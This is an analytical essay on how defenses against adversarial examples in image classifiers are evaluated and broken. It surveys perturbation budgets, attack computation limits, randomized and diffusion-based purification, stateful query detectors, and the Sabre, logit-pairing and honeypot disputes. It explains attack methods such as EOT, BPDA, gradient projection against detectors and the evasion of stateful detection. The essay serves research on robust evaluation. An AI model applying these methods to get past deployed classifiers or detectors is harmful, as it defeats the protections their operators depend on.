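The rounding example also shows how a network can be robust under one distance measure and fragile under another. Rounding removes any number of changes smaller than 0.5, but it can't undo a pixel's change from black to white. Learning something similar to rounding will therefore help a network against L∞ changes of 0.3, but not against the elastic-net attack.

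### The same attack on a defense with no budget

Pin-Yu Chen, one of the two people who attacked Mądry's network, also worked with Lu and colleagues to attack MagNet, the defense that cleans images with autoencoders. They used the elastic-net attack again, on 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset. On MNIST, with MagNet's default settings and an attack confidence of 15, accuracy was 90% under the ordinary L2 attack and 9.7% under the elastic-net attack. On CIFAR-10, with each attack at its best settings, about 80% of the elastic-net images got past MagNet, compared with 52% of the L2 images.

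This time the attack does count against the claim, because Meng and Chen had set no budget that an L1 image could exceed. (A critic would still have to show that the altered digit looks like the original digit, or the "attack" could consist of drawing a different one.)

However, Lu and colleagues trained their own MagNet and could not reproduce the original paper's results, which weakens the evidence. On CIFAR-10, 52% of ordinary L2 images got past their copy, which suggests that it was weaker there than the one Meng and Chen had tested. The MNIST result is more convincing because the same copy stopped at least 90% of the L2 images at every confidence setting.

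### What real attackers need

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that most defenses against small changes, at least when presented as security measures, address the wrong threat even if their claims are true. They looked for a real product or system whose attackers would need to make a change that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example.

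Their examples of plausible attackers have other constraints. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers want the stream to stay up and will tolerate a cropped picture. A spammer who sends an advertisement as an image can compose it from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. A group banned from a building can send whichever member is easiest to disguise. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

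Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry's MNIST network against an attacker who only had to keep the digit readable. When they changed only background pixels, those more than two steps from any bright pixel, accuracy fell to 0%. They also tried drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle. The network made a mistake after a median of six tries, and this attack needed no access to the weights.

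A larger budget would not fix this, because the altered digits were so far from the originals by every Lp distance that a budget covering them would also cover images of other digits. Even shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, which people hardly notice, is a large change by these measures. The problem comes from using distance from the original to decide which images are allowed, not from the choice of 0.3.

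An attacker may not need to alter an image at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defenses make this easier because training for robustness reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network was 95.2% accurate with ordinary training and 87.3% accurate with adversarial training, so an attacker would need about 21 images on average to find an error in the first case and about 8 in the second.

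The five authors did not fully agree on this point. Ian Goodfellow, who also coauthored the paper that introduced FGSM, argues in a separate passage that the frequency of errors on ordinary images is only one consideration. For security, it also matters whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it reliably and use it on many models. A method that works on nearly every photograph is therefore more useful to an attacker than a mistake on one odd photograph.

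### The case for a fixed budget

Goodfellow also helped write the 2019 guide, in which Carlini and colleagues concede that limits of this type are "highly limited" and don't match real threats, but defend them because they are precise. Under a fixed limit, robustness is a number that can in principle be computed, and separate groups can use it to compare their defenses. Nobody disputes the ranking of the contest's 88.00% and 89.62% results, for example, because every entry on the white-box leaderboard faced the same network and the same limit of 0.3.

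Carlini and colleagues also argue that a model which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker. This is convincing for attackers who control the digital file, since they can make any change, including a small one. It is less convincing for attackers who have to print a sign and rely on a camera to pick up faint differences. In either case, a model that withstands small changes may still fail against a line drawn across the page.

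Gilmer and colleagues accept that measurable rules have helped research, and cite the number of papers that use them. They say Goodfellow and colleagues intended small-change attacks as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder problems. But they object that the best defenses train directly on the toy problem's measure, and that the resulting robustness has not carried over.

One alternative is to let people judge the images. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* describes a contest in which attackers could submit any picture. A classifier lost if it confidently answered "bird" for a picture that every human labeler had called a bicycle. This rule covers rotated, redrawn and newly photographed images, none of which fit a distance budget. But checking an attack requires a panel of people instead of calculating a distance, and the result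 depends on whom the organizers ask.

Defenders can also claim robustness to several kinds of change at once. An image then counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them, as with several attacks under one distance. A defense with 70% robust accuracy at L∞ 8/255 and 70% at L2 0.5 could have anywhere from 40% to 70% against both. For defenses that claim general robustness, Carlini and colleagues recommend also testing rotations, shifts, random noise, and common corruptions such as blur, and keeping all of these out of training.

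A fixed budget can also allow the attacker too much. Fort claimed in 2025 that some changes within 8/255 alter what people see. If that is right, the limit permits changes to an image's meaning even though it excludes a harmless one-pixel shift.

The 2026 attack on commercial assistants by Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues comes closer to the example that Gilmer and colleagues could not find, because its images had to look normal to people. But an image can look normal without staying within 8/255 of the original at every pixel. An attacker who could not succeed within that limit could try a larger change where nobody would look, or start from a different photograph.

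## Can a defense limit the attacker's computation?

The perturbation budget limits which images an attacker may submit. Some defenders have also relied on limits to the attacker's computation, either by testing only short attacks or by arguing that a stronger attack would take too long.

Athalye and colleagues call it "not meaningful" to restrict an attacker's computation artificially, for example to fewer than several thousand steps. They write that a defense is no more robust than another just because finding an adversarial image takes ten seconds instead of one. Carlini and colleagues go further in their 2019 guide and tell defenders to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker, who will spend as long as it takes to develop the best attack.

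Cryptography seems to offer a precedent for limiting the attacker's computation. Garg, Jha and colleagues point out in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) that someone with unlimited computing power can break any method that encrypts a long message with a short key. People still use such methods because nobody has unlimited computing power. A defender could make the same assumption about an attacker.

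### Steps and keys

One step of PGD requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. If that takes 10 milliseconds on a single graphics processor, ten steps take a tenth of a second and 1,000 steps take ten seconds. Carlini and colleagues mention a case in which attackers needed a million steps, which would take less than three hours at that speed.

A 128-bit key has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A million machines, each testing a trillion keys per second, would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. A hundred times as many machines would still need about 110 billion years.

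Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of searching for it, so a hundredfold increase in work corresponds to less than seven bits, and a million steps to about 20. Athalye and colleagues are therefore right about a limit of a few thousand steps, which anyone with a graphics processor can exceed. Cryptographers are also right to rely on computational limits, because nobody can reach the ones they use.

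In cryptography, lengthening a key by one bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the defender. Making a classifier ten times slower makes every attack step ten times slower, but it also slows the defender by the same factor on every image, including the great majority that nobody has altered.

A step count also describes only one method of attack. Carlini's first attack on AI-Guardian needed hundreds of thousands of queries, and his later attack on the same defense needed 785. Better methods can also break ciphers, but cipher designers try to estimate how much computation the best known attack needs and leave a wide margin above it. A defender who has run PGD for ten steps has not made that estimate or left a margin.

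### Signed inputs

Garg and colleagues asked whether there is any classification task in which adversarial inputs exist but no attacker could find them in a reasonable time. The usual definition of robust accuracy can't express this, because it counts a misclassified input whether or not anyone can find it. They therefore define robustness as a game. The attacker receives an input $x$, may query the classifier $h$, and wins by returning an input within the budget that $h$ mislabels without rejecting. With $A$ for the attacker's method and ⊥ for a rejection, the attacker's best chance of winning is

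$$\max_{A}\; \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,h(A(x)) \notin \{y, \bot\}\,\big]$$

The maximum covers every possible method for ordinary robustness, but only polynomial-time methods for computational robustness. A polynomial-time method's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

Their construction starts from a classifier that makes few mistakes on unaltered inputs, say 5%, but that an attacker can fool 95% of the time. They then change the task by attaching a digital signature to every input. A signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret signing key can produce, but that anyone can check with a matching public key. An input now has three parts:

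$$\bar{x} = \big(x,\ \sigma_x,\ [vk_x]\big)$$

where $\sigma_x$ is the signature on $x$ and $[vk_x]$ is the public key, written in an error-correcting code. The new classifier checks the signature and rejects the input if the check fails. Otherwise it passes $x$ to the old classifier.

Changing only the signature doesn't help the attacker, because $x$ and its label stay the same. Changing $x$ requires a new signature, which is infeasible to produce without the signing key. The attacker could also replace the public key with one whose signing key they know, but the error-correcting code makes any two keys differ in so many places that the swap exceeds the budget. An efficient attacker therefore wins no more than about 5% of the time. An attacker with unlimited computation can alter $x$, find a matching signature by trying every string, and win 95% of the time.

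Unlike AI-Guardian, this classifier contains no secret that an attacker could extract. Each input has its own key pair, and whoever creates the input can discard the signing key after using it.

Garg and colleagues also construct a two-label task in which the classifier must label every input. Efficient attackers almost never succeed, while attackers with unlimited computation succeed about half the time, which makes the classifier no better than random guessing.

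Both results assume that some computations are easy to do but hard to reverse, which nobody has proved. Garg and colleagues show that an assumption of this sort is unavoidable. If efficient attackers do worse than unlimited ones on a task whose inputs are easy to generate, then one can also generate logic puzzles that have solutions no efficient algorithm can find. A defender who says that adversarial images exist but are infeasible to find is therefore claiming to have a hard computational problem, and should be able to say what it is.

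The construction doesn't carry over to ordinary photographs, which have no signatures, and Garg and colleagues leave image classification as an open question. A camera could sign its pictures, but the classifier would then reject any picture that someone had cropped or recompressed. It would also accept a properly signed photograph of a doctored road sign. Computational hardness can't help with every task. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier proof that efficient attackers can find adversarial inputs when the entries of an input are independent and distance is the number of entries changed. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, so that proof doesn't settle the question for images.

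### Adversarial logit pairing

In the best-known dispute over the length of an attack, nobody had proposed a hard problem. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained a network on ordinary images and PGD images together. They added a penalty when the network gave different scores to an image $x_i$ and its altered version $\tilde{x}_i$:

$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(f(x_i),\, f(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

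Here $J$ is the usual training loss, $f$ gives the network's scores, $L$ measures how far apart two sets of scores are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

"Adversarial Logit Pairing" reported 27.9% white-box accuracy on ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 16/255, twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The same training without the logit-pairing penalty gave 3.9%, and the best earlier defense had 1.5%. All three figures are for targeted attacks of at most ten steps.

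Their threat model limits the L∞ size of the change and gives the white-box attacker full information about the network. It sets no limit on computation, so an attack that runs longer stays within it.

Using few steps in training is reasonable because each step adds a full pass through the network for every training image. Kannan and colleagues needed 53 graphics processors and about six days. Testing takes much less computation. At 10 milliseconds a step, one processor could run 1,000 steps on each of 1,000 images in less than three hours.

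Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked a network released by Kannan and colleagues in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They first ran the released evaluation code and found that raising the number of steps from the default 20 to 100 reduced accuracy considerably. They then ran their own PGD for up to 1,000 steps with the same 16/255 budget. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label for 98.6% of the images. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

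Logit pairing slowed the attack. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around some test images and found a bumpier surface than for an undefended network, with the loss sometimes pushed down close to the image. The attack needed more steps to converge, but at 16/255 both networks fell to roughly 0% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues had described this case, in which the attack takes longer but the defense is no more robust.

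According to Engstrom and colleagues, Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in a private reply but said that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released and were still investigating.

The reply matters because the two numbers describe different networks. Kannan and colleagues used InceptionV3 for their ImageNet results. Engstrom and colleagues attacked a ResNet, and in the notes to their code, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, they give the image size as 64 × 64 pixels. The 0.6% is therefore strong evidence against the method, but not a new measurement of the network that scored 27.9%, on which only Kannan and colleagues could run the longer attack.

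Two of them, Kurakin and Goodfellow, soon endorsed the critics' standard by helping to write the 2019 guide, which includes the objection to short attacks. The guide also recommends that researchers release the same model they evaluated, since a different one is "significantly less useful".

### Restarts

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested a second released model, which Kannan and colleagues had tuned for Tiny ImageNet. Its accuracy was 31.8% against PGD with ten steps, 10.0% with 400 larger steps, and 3.6% when they repeated the longer search from 100 random starting points.

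Restarts help because a search that follows the gradient can get stuck on a bump in the loss. If one start finds an adversarial image with probability $p$, then the probability that at least one of $k$ independent starts does is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If one starting point in a thousand leads to an adversarial image, an attack has a 90% chance of failing with 100 starts but will almost certainly succeed with 10,000. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss from 10,000 starts on individual images and found cases where only a few starts led to an adversarial image.

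They also tested two cheaper methods from the same paper by Kannan and colleagues. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the scores of two randomly chosen ordinary images, and logit squeezing penalizes large scores. Kannan and colleagues had released no models for either, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own. These are the accuracies on 1,000 handwritten digits, with an L∞ budget of 0.3:

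| Training method | 40 steps, 1 start | 200 larger steps, 1 start | 200 larger steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The strongest attack used two million steps per digit, which is 50,000 times as many as the weakest but still only about 2<sup>21</sup>. The adversarially trained network lost 7.2 points from the same increase, so a long search doesn't break every defense.

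Mosbach and colleagues ran a gradient-free attack from a single start, and it left clean logit pairing at 44.8% accuracy. Running the ordinary attack for longer lowered accuracy more, so the gradient-free attack would not have exposed the problem as clearly.

Adversarial logit pairing did better than the two methods that need less computation. On digits, a network trained with the pairing penalty and no other adversarial training kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack. Adding the penalty to adversarial training raised accuracy by 1.7 points in one version and lowered it by 2.3 in another. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255, the same comparisons gave a gain of 3.2 points and a loss of 0.3. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the penalty may add a little robustness, far less than the original paper had claimed. They couldn't rule out that even this gain came from a distorted loss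 surface.

Defenses for language models raise the same question about how hard the attacker has searched. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that the answer is less certain for these models, because the space of possible prompts is unbounded and people still find better attacks by hand than automated searches do.

### 12,528 ways to pad an image

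Kannan and colleagues didn't discuss longer attacks. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, did consider a stronger attack than the ones they ran, and dismissed it as infeasible. Their defense takes an image 299 pixels wide, resizes it to a random width from 299 to 330, and places it at a random position on a black square 331 pixels wide. The number of possible results is

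$$\sum_{r=299}^{330} (331 - r + 1)^2 = 12{,}528$$

Xie and colleagues wrote that the strongest attacker would take all these patterns into account. They called this "computationally impossible" because fooling so many patterns at once would take an extremely long time and might not converge. They tested three weaker attackers instead. One didn't know about the random layers, another attacked a single fixed pattern, and the third attacked a small fixed set of patterns.

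The defense did very well against the attacker who didn't know about it. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, reduced the undefended InceptionV3 to 0% accuracy, but the defended network was 98.3% accurate on the same images. According to Athalye and colleagues, the strongest of the original attacks reduced the defended network's accuracy to 32.8%, counting only images it had originally classified correctly.

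Athalye and colleagues then used expectation over transformation (EOT) to average the gradient over random patterns. Accuracy fell to 0% with an L∞ budget of 0.031, and the network gave every image the label they had chosen. They counted an image as a success only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten.

Even the crudest version of the attack was possible, contrary to the estimate. As a secret key, 12,528 patterns amount to less than 14 bits. Computing the gradient for every pattern would take about two minutes per step at 10 milliseconds each, so 1,000 steps would take about 35 hours for one image. That is slow but feasible for an attacker with a single valuable target.

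An attacker also doesn't need all the patterns. A modest sample gives a good estimate of the average gradient however many patterns there are, just as the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people are asked and hardly at all on the size of the country. The attacker has to draw a fresh sample at each step, because an attack on a fixed set can overfit to that set. Athalye and colleagues found that this had happened in the original experiment.

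Similar patterns help the attacker too. Moving a picture by one pixel gives the network almost the same input, so an image that fools the network under one pattern will often fool it under neighboring patterns. By contrast, a cipher key that is wrong by one bit is useless, and the attacker can't tell that it was close. Carlini and colleagues warn more generally in their guide that even an exponentially large number of random choices may not make a defense exponentially harder to attack.

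The attack stayed within what Xie and colleagues had claimed. They had said that random transformations can resist white-box iterative attacks, and had tested single-step attacks with changes of up to 10/255, which is more than the attack's limit of 0.031. They had predicted that nobody could carry out the attack, but they had not excluded the stronger attacker from their threat model. Their second place among 107 teams in the 2017 NIPS competition still stands because that contest was black-box.

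### Trying the same defense again

Restarts take place on the attacker's own machine. Against a defense that makes random choices, an attacker can also submit the same image repeatedly and wait for a favorable draw. If one submission succeeds with probability 0.1 and the draws are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

Suppose a randomized defense has an independent 90% chance of classifying each attacked image correctly on each try. Its average accuracy under attack is 90%, but if each image is submitted 20 times, only about 12% are classified correctly every time. A deterministic defense that always fails on the same 10% of images also has 90% accuracy, and resubmitting the images doesn't change that. A test that submits each image once therefore doesn't distinguish the two defenses.

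In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) advise designers of white-box defenses to avoid randomness where they can, because it helps persistent attackers and because a deterministic version is easier to evaluate.

Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten tries, a much stricter standard than a persistent attacker needs to meet. This test is good for showing that a defense has failed, since nobody can attribute the result to luck. But a defender who used it to define robustness would greatly overstate the protection, because an image would count as safe if the network classified it correctly even once in ten tries.

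A defender can reduce the advantage of repeated attempts by classifying each image several times and taking a majority vote. With 21 draws and a 0.1 chance of error on each, the majority is wrong about once in a million submissions. But every classification then takes 21 times as much computation, and voting doesn't protect against an image that fools most draws, which is what EOT searches for. The defender could instead derive the random choices from the image itself, so that the same file always gets the same answer. An attacker could get around that by slightly changing one pixel before each try.

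### Diffusion purification

Defenses that clean an image with a diffusion model combine randomness with a very long computation. They add random noise to the input to drown out the adversarial change, then run the diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images in many small steps, and classify the result.

An attacker who computes an exact gradient in the ordinary way has to store the intermediate results of every denoising step, so 100 steps need about 100 times the memory of one. Nie, Guo and colleagues, who proposed the defense DiffPure in 2022, avoided this by using the adjoint method. It computes the gradient by solving a second equation backward and needs little memory. They reported about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

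Lee and Kim (2023) questioned this result in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. They computed gradients directly through a version of the process with fewer steps and combined PGD with EOT, which reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 47%. The budget was the same, and no claim made for DiffPure depended on the attacker having limited memory, so the lower figure replaces the higher one as the upper bound on its robustness.

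Memory was never a firm limit, because an attacker can store only the input to each denoising step and recompute the rest when needed. This takes more time but far less memory.

An attack with 100 PGD steps, 20 random draws per step and 100 denoising steps per draw requires 200,000 pairs of forward and backward passes. At 10 milliseconds per pair, one processor needs a little over half an hour for one image and about 230 days for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. An attacker who needs only one image can easily wait half an hour, but a researcher who wants to measure accuracy may have to use a small sample or a weaker attack. A defense that requires this much computation can therefore hinder its own evaluation more than it hinders an attack.

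*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) returns to both problems. Kassis and colleagues report errors in the gradients that earlier evaluations used, and object that those evaluations cleaned and classified each adversarial image only once, which ignores an attacker who submits it again. When they corrected for both, the defense collapsed, though a vote over several cleaned copies restored part of its robustness.

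### Queries that the defender can count

A defender cannot see or stop the steps an attacker runs on their own machine, so it cannot enforce a limit on them. The defender can enforce a limit on queries, because they arrive at its server, which can count them, charge for them or refuse them.

A limit on the attacker's computation could matter. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but black-box attacks often take far more queries, sometimes over 100,000. At a tenth of a cent per query, 100,000 queries would cost $100 for each image. That price might deter a spammer, but it would not deter someone trying to get past a single important check.

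Counting queries does not reliably distinguish attackers from honest customers, who may also send many images. Stateful detection tries to be more selective by recording past queries and looking for nearly identical images, since query attacks tend to send long series of them. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) reduces each image to a set of short fingerprints so that the server can quickly compare it with earlier ones. Stateful detection would probably have flagged the 785 almost identical images in Carlini's attack on AI-Guardian.

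Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) attacked Blacklight and similar systems in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*. Their attacker learns from the server's rejections of its first queries how similar two images can be, then keeps later queries just far enough apart to avoid rejection. This raised the success rate of existing attacks from almost zero to almost 100% in some tests, with a reasonable number of queries.

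A company can limit an attacker to 1,000 queries by closing accounts, as long as attackers can't easily open new ones. If the company instead claims that a detector will catch the attacker before then, that claim needs to be tested against someone who knows how the detector works. Neither approach affects an attacker who has the model's weights or a good substitute, because that attacker can search privately for a week and then send one image.

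## Can authors exclude attacks or change the defense after a break?

Most disputes over a broken defense concern one fixed version of it, but Sabre's code changed between attacks. Its authors also argued that some attacks fell outside their threat model.

### Four breaks of Sabre

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) cleans an input before classifying it. It filters the input's frequency components and uses a neural network to rebuild the input from what remains. Diallo and Patras presented the defense at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted AI-Guardian a year earlier. According to a summary of their talk, the attacker has complete knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters, which makes this a white-box claim, and Sabre closes the gap between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy on attacked ones.

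Carlini found that the evaluation code put the whole filter inside a BPDA wrapper. Any attack run through this code therefore used a substitute for the filter's gradient, although the filter's own gradient was usable and much better. Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line, and accuracy fell to 0%.

Diallo and Patras answered that their first code release had been incomplete, and they released a new version. It rounded the pixel values, a step that the paper had not described. The code, which Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, reproduces, chooses the number of decimals from the perturbation budget ε:

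$$\text{decimals} = \max\big(\min(-\lfloor \log_{10}(1.25\,\varepsilon) \rfloor - 1,\; 1),\; 0\big)$$

With the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, this gives zero decimals, so every pixel becomes pure black or pure white. With the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, it gives one decimal.

This time the evaluation lacked the substitute gradient it needed for the rounding step. Carlini again changed one line, to wrap that step in BPDA, and accuracy fell below the baseline.

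The rounding step would have made the results hard to interpret even if the second version had withstood attack. Rounding alone undoes many L∞ attacks on MNIST digits, so Diallo and Patras would have had to compare Sabre with a classifier that only rounds to show that its filter helped. Rounding helps much less on CIFAR-10. If pixel values are evenly spread, a change of 8/255 can make about six in ten round to a different value, because the boundaries between one-decimal values are 0.1 apart. The formula also needs ε as an input, which would have to be fixed in advance in a deployed system because its operators can't know how far someone has altered an incoming picture.

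When Carlini sent Diallo and Patras the second attack, they replied that the defense needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. By his account, they didn't describe the adjustment or supply the code. He emailed them six times over six weeks and asked the conference's program chairs for help, then published his critique on May 6, 2024, two weeks before the conference. The third version arrived later that month. It changed about 300 lines, and the paper didn't describe those changes either. Carlini disabled one line during the attack, and accuracy fell to 0% again. He revised his paper on May 27 and July 1, and the July revision includes a fourth break.

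Diallo and Patras defended the omissions by saying that the missing details were not fundamental to the method and that a conference paper has limited space. Carlini replied that if the new component, a rounding step, was unnecessary, the defense was insecure with or without it, and if it was necessary, the paper should have described it. The rounding may also have been in the code behind the published results, with Diallo and Patras underestimating its importance. In that case the results would have come from a real experiment, but Carlini would still be right that the paper should have described the rounding. A dated history of the code could show whether they added it before or after the first break.

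The conference does not seem to have published a correction. Diallo lists the paper on a personal web page, which has news up to November 2025, but does not mention the breaks or a revised version there.

### Two meanings of "adaptive attack"

Carlini's paper includes a written reply from Diallo and Patras to three of its sections. Carlini had criticized them, among other things, for not testing Sabre with adaptive attacks. They answered that they had, because they took "adaptive" to mean choosing the most effective of several existing attacks. They left attacks designed specifically for Sabre to future work.

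Carlini uses the word in the sense that he and others had given it in their 2019 guide and in the 2020 study of thirteen defenses, where an adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defense. The term does vary. Mahmood and colleagues, for example, called an attacker adaptive for training a substitute on the defended model's answers. Diallo and Patras were therefore free to use their own definition if they stated it, but the two kinds of test measure different things. Suppose an evaluation uses existing attacks $A_1, \dots, A_m$ and picks the best one separately for each image. It measures

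$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,f(A_i(x)) = y \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, m\,\big]$$

This is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, which may be much lower.

Adding more attacks to an evaluation helps only if they fail for different reasons. The wrapper in Sabre's first release was part of the code for the defended model, so every attack that computed a gradient through this model used the same poor substitute. Even the best of 50 such attacks could have missed the problem.

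Even under the authors' own definition, the first two breaks still count against the claim if attacks designed for Sabre are left to future work. The first break ran the authors' attack code without the wrapper, which is an ordinary gradient attack on the whole model. The second used BPDA, which dates from 2018 and was already in the first release. Someone choosing the best existing attack could have found both.

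Authors may reasonably leave some attacks to later research, because nobody can try everything, but they then have to limit their claim to the attacks they tested. If the paper had claimed only that Sabre resists these attacks as run, a new attack couldn't have refuted the claim. A claim of robustness to attackers who know the whole model also covers attacks that nobody has designed yet.

### Can a threat model name methods?

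Carlini had also criticized the lack of gradient-free attacks and random-noise tests. Diallo and Patras replied that these were outside their threat model, which covered gradient-based attackers.

Gradient-free attacks need less access than gradient attacks, and anyone with the model's weights can run both. A threat model that allows gradient attacks but excludes gradient-free ones assumes that a well-informed attacker will give up an easier option, though nothing forces them to.

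Mądry and colleagues offered their conjecture about attackers who use only gradients as a reason to trust their tests with PGD. They didn't use it to exclude other attacks from their claim or their contest.

A limit on the attacker's methods can be realistic when something outside the threat model enforces it. PubDef, the defense against attacks computed on public models, excludes attacks that need many queries and relies on the company's server to watch for them. Testing against one method also makes sense if a company wants to stop a particular program that criminals already share, though the claim would hold only until somebody changed the program. A defender with secret weights has more reason to exclude gradient attacks than gradient-free ones, because the attacker can't compute the gradient. Diallo and Patras, however, excluded the attacks that need the least access.

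Random noise would have been a useful test even if no real attacker used it. Athalye and colleagues list it among the checks for gradient masking. If random sampling finds a misclassified image within the budget and PGD doesn't, then PGD has failed on an image where it could have succeeded. The claim about gradient-based attackers depends on PGD working properly, so the noise test is relevant to that claim too. Passing the test doesn't show that a defense is robust, though, because random changes rarely fool even an undefended network.

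When a threat model allows only some attack methods, an evaluation can miss stronger attacks, as Sabre's results show. Carlini pointed out that in one comparison, the paper reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. Diallo and Patras explained that the defense removes noise from its inputs and so becomes more accurate. Carlini replied that an attacker would then do better than the paper's attacks by leaving the image unchanged.

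The explanation may account for the 94%, but the figure still doesn't measure robustness. Robust accuracy can't exceed the 83% accuracy on unaltered pictures, because the unaltered picture is always within the attacker's budget. At least 11 of every 100 pictures must have been mislabeled before the attack and labeled correctly after it, and a sensible attacker would have left those unchanged. But leaving a picture unchanged isn't a gradient-based method, so if the threat model covered only gradient-based methods, Sabre could count as 94% robust while mislabeling 17% of unaltered pictures.

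### The honeypot defense

The honeypot defense also changed after a break, but its own paper, *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019), describes both the break and the changes. The defense plants backdoors in a classifier, as AI-Guardian later did, but uses them as bait. It trains the network to output a given label whenever an image contains a faint pattern Δ, the "trapdoor". An attacker who looks for a small change that produces that label should then find something similar to the trapdoor, because that is the easiest way to produce the label.

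The detector compares the activity of the network's neurons with a stored signature. Write $g(x)$ for the activations in a late layer. The signature is their average over images that contain the trapdoor, and the system rejects an input $x'$ if the angle between the two is small enough:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[g(x+\Delta)\big], \qquad \text{reject if } \cos\big(g(x'), S\big) > \varphi$$

Shan and colleagues' basic attacker has the network's weights but not the training data or the detector. They then distinguish three levels of additional knowledge. A static attacker doesn't know about the defense, a skilled one knows that trapdoors exist, and an "oracle" knows every detail, including the signature. They use the oracle's results as a lower bound on how well the defense works, so their threat model includes attacks that use the signature.

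The detector caught at least 94% of adversarial images from six standard attacks while rejecting 5% of ordinary images. Shan and colleagues also considered an attacker who had obtained the original network without trapdoors. At most 3% of the images this attacker computed on that network fooled the one with trapdoors.

After the ACM CCS conference accepted the paper, Carlini offered to test the defense. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) attacked the network with its trapdoors in place and measured the result by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Shan and colleagues had reported at least 0.97 against earlier attacks and 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attack, which had 6.3 times the usual budget.

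Carlini kept to the original L∞ budget of 8/255. He first maximized the classification loss minus a weighted penalty for resembling the signature, and the AUC fell to 0.46. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini couldn't explain the difference. The weight mattered a great deal, and he settled on 8 after finding 5 too small and 10 too large.

His second attack needed no weight. If the network already mislabels the image, each step only reduces its resemblance to the signature. Otherwise, the step increases the classification loss, but without the part of it that would affect detection. With $g_x$ for the gradient of the classification loss and $g_d$ for the gradient of the detector's score, that step follows

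$$g_x - \frac{g_d \cdot g_x}{\|g_d\|^2}\, g_d$$

Carlini's paper divides by $\|g_d\|\,\|g_x\|$, which removes exactly the right part only when the two gradients have the same length. The attack lowered the AUC to 0.02, and the detector caught none of the images at a false-positive rate of 10%. Reversing the detector's rule, so that it rejected images with unusually low scores, would have helped only briefly, because an attacker who knew about the reversal could stop lowering the score once it looked ordinary.

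Keeping the signature secret didn't help much either. The defense makes ordinary attacks produce images with activations close to the signature, so an attacker can estimate the signature by running an ordinary attack on many images and averaging the resulting activations. Shan and colleagues named this the vault attack.

### What Shan and colleagues changed

They described both attacks in the final version of their paper, conceded that they "effectively break" the basic defense, and tested two countermeasures. One compares only a random sample of the neurons, and the defender can change the sample at any time. The other plants several trapdoors for each label. They considered 10,000 steps, which the attacks needed, a reasonable number for an attacker.

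On handwritten digits, an attacker who knew the signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the basic defense. When the detector used a random 5% of the neurons, the success rate fell to about 40%. Extra trapdoors made little difference to this attack. The two countermeasures together reduced the vault attack's success rate to below 40%.

These are large improvements, but a detector that misses up to 40% of attacks is much weaker than one that catches 94%. Shan and colleagues called the results preliminary and wrote that much more work was needed. They describe no attack that averages over the random samples of neurons, as EOT would, so 40% is only a lower bound on the success rate an attacker can achieve against that version.

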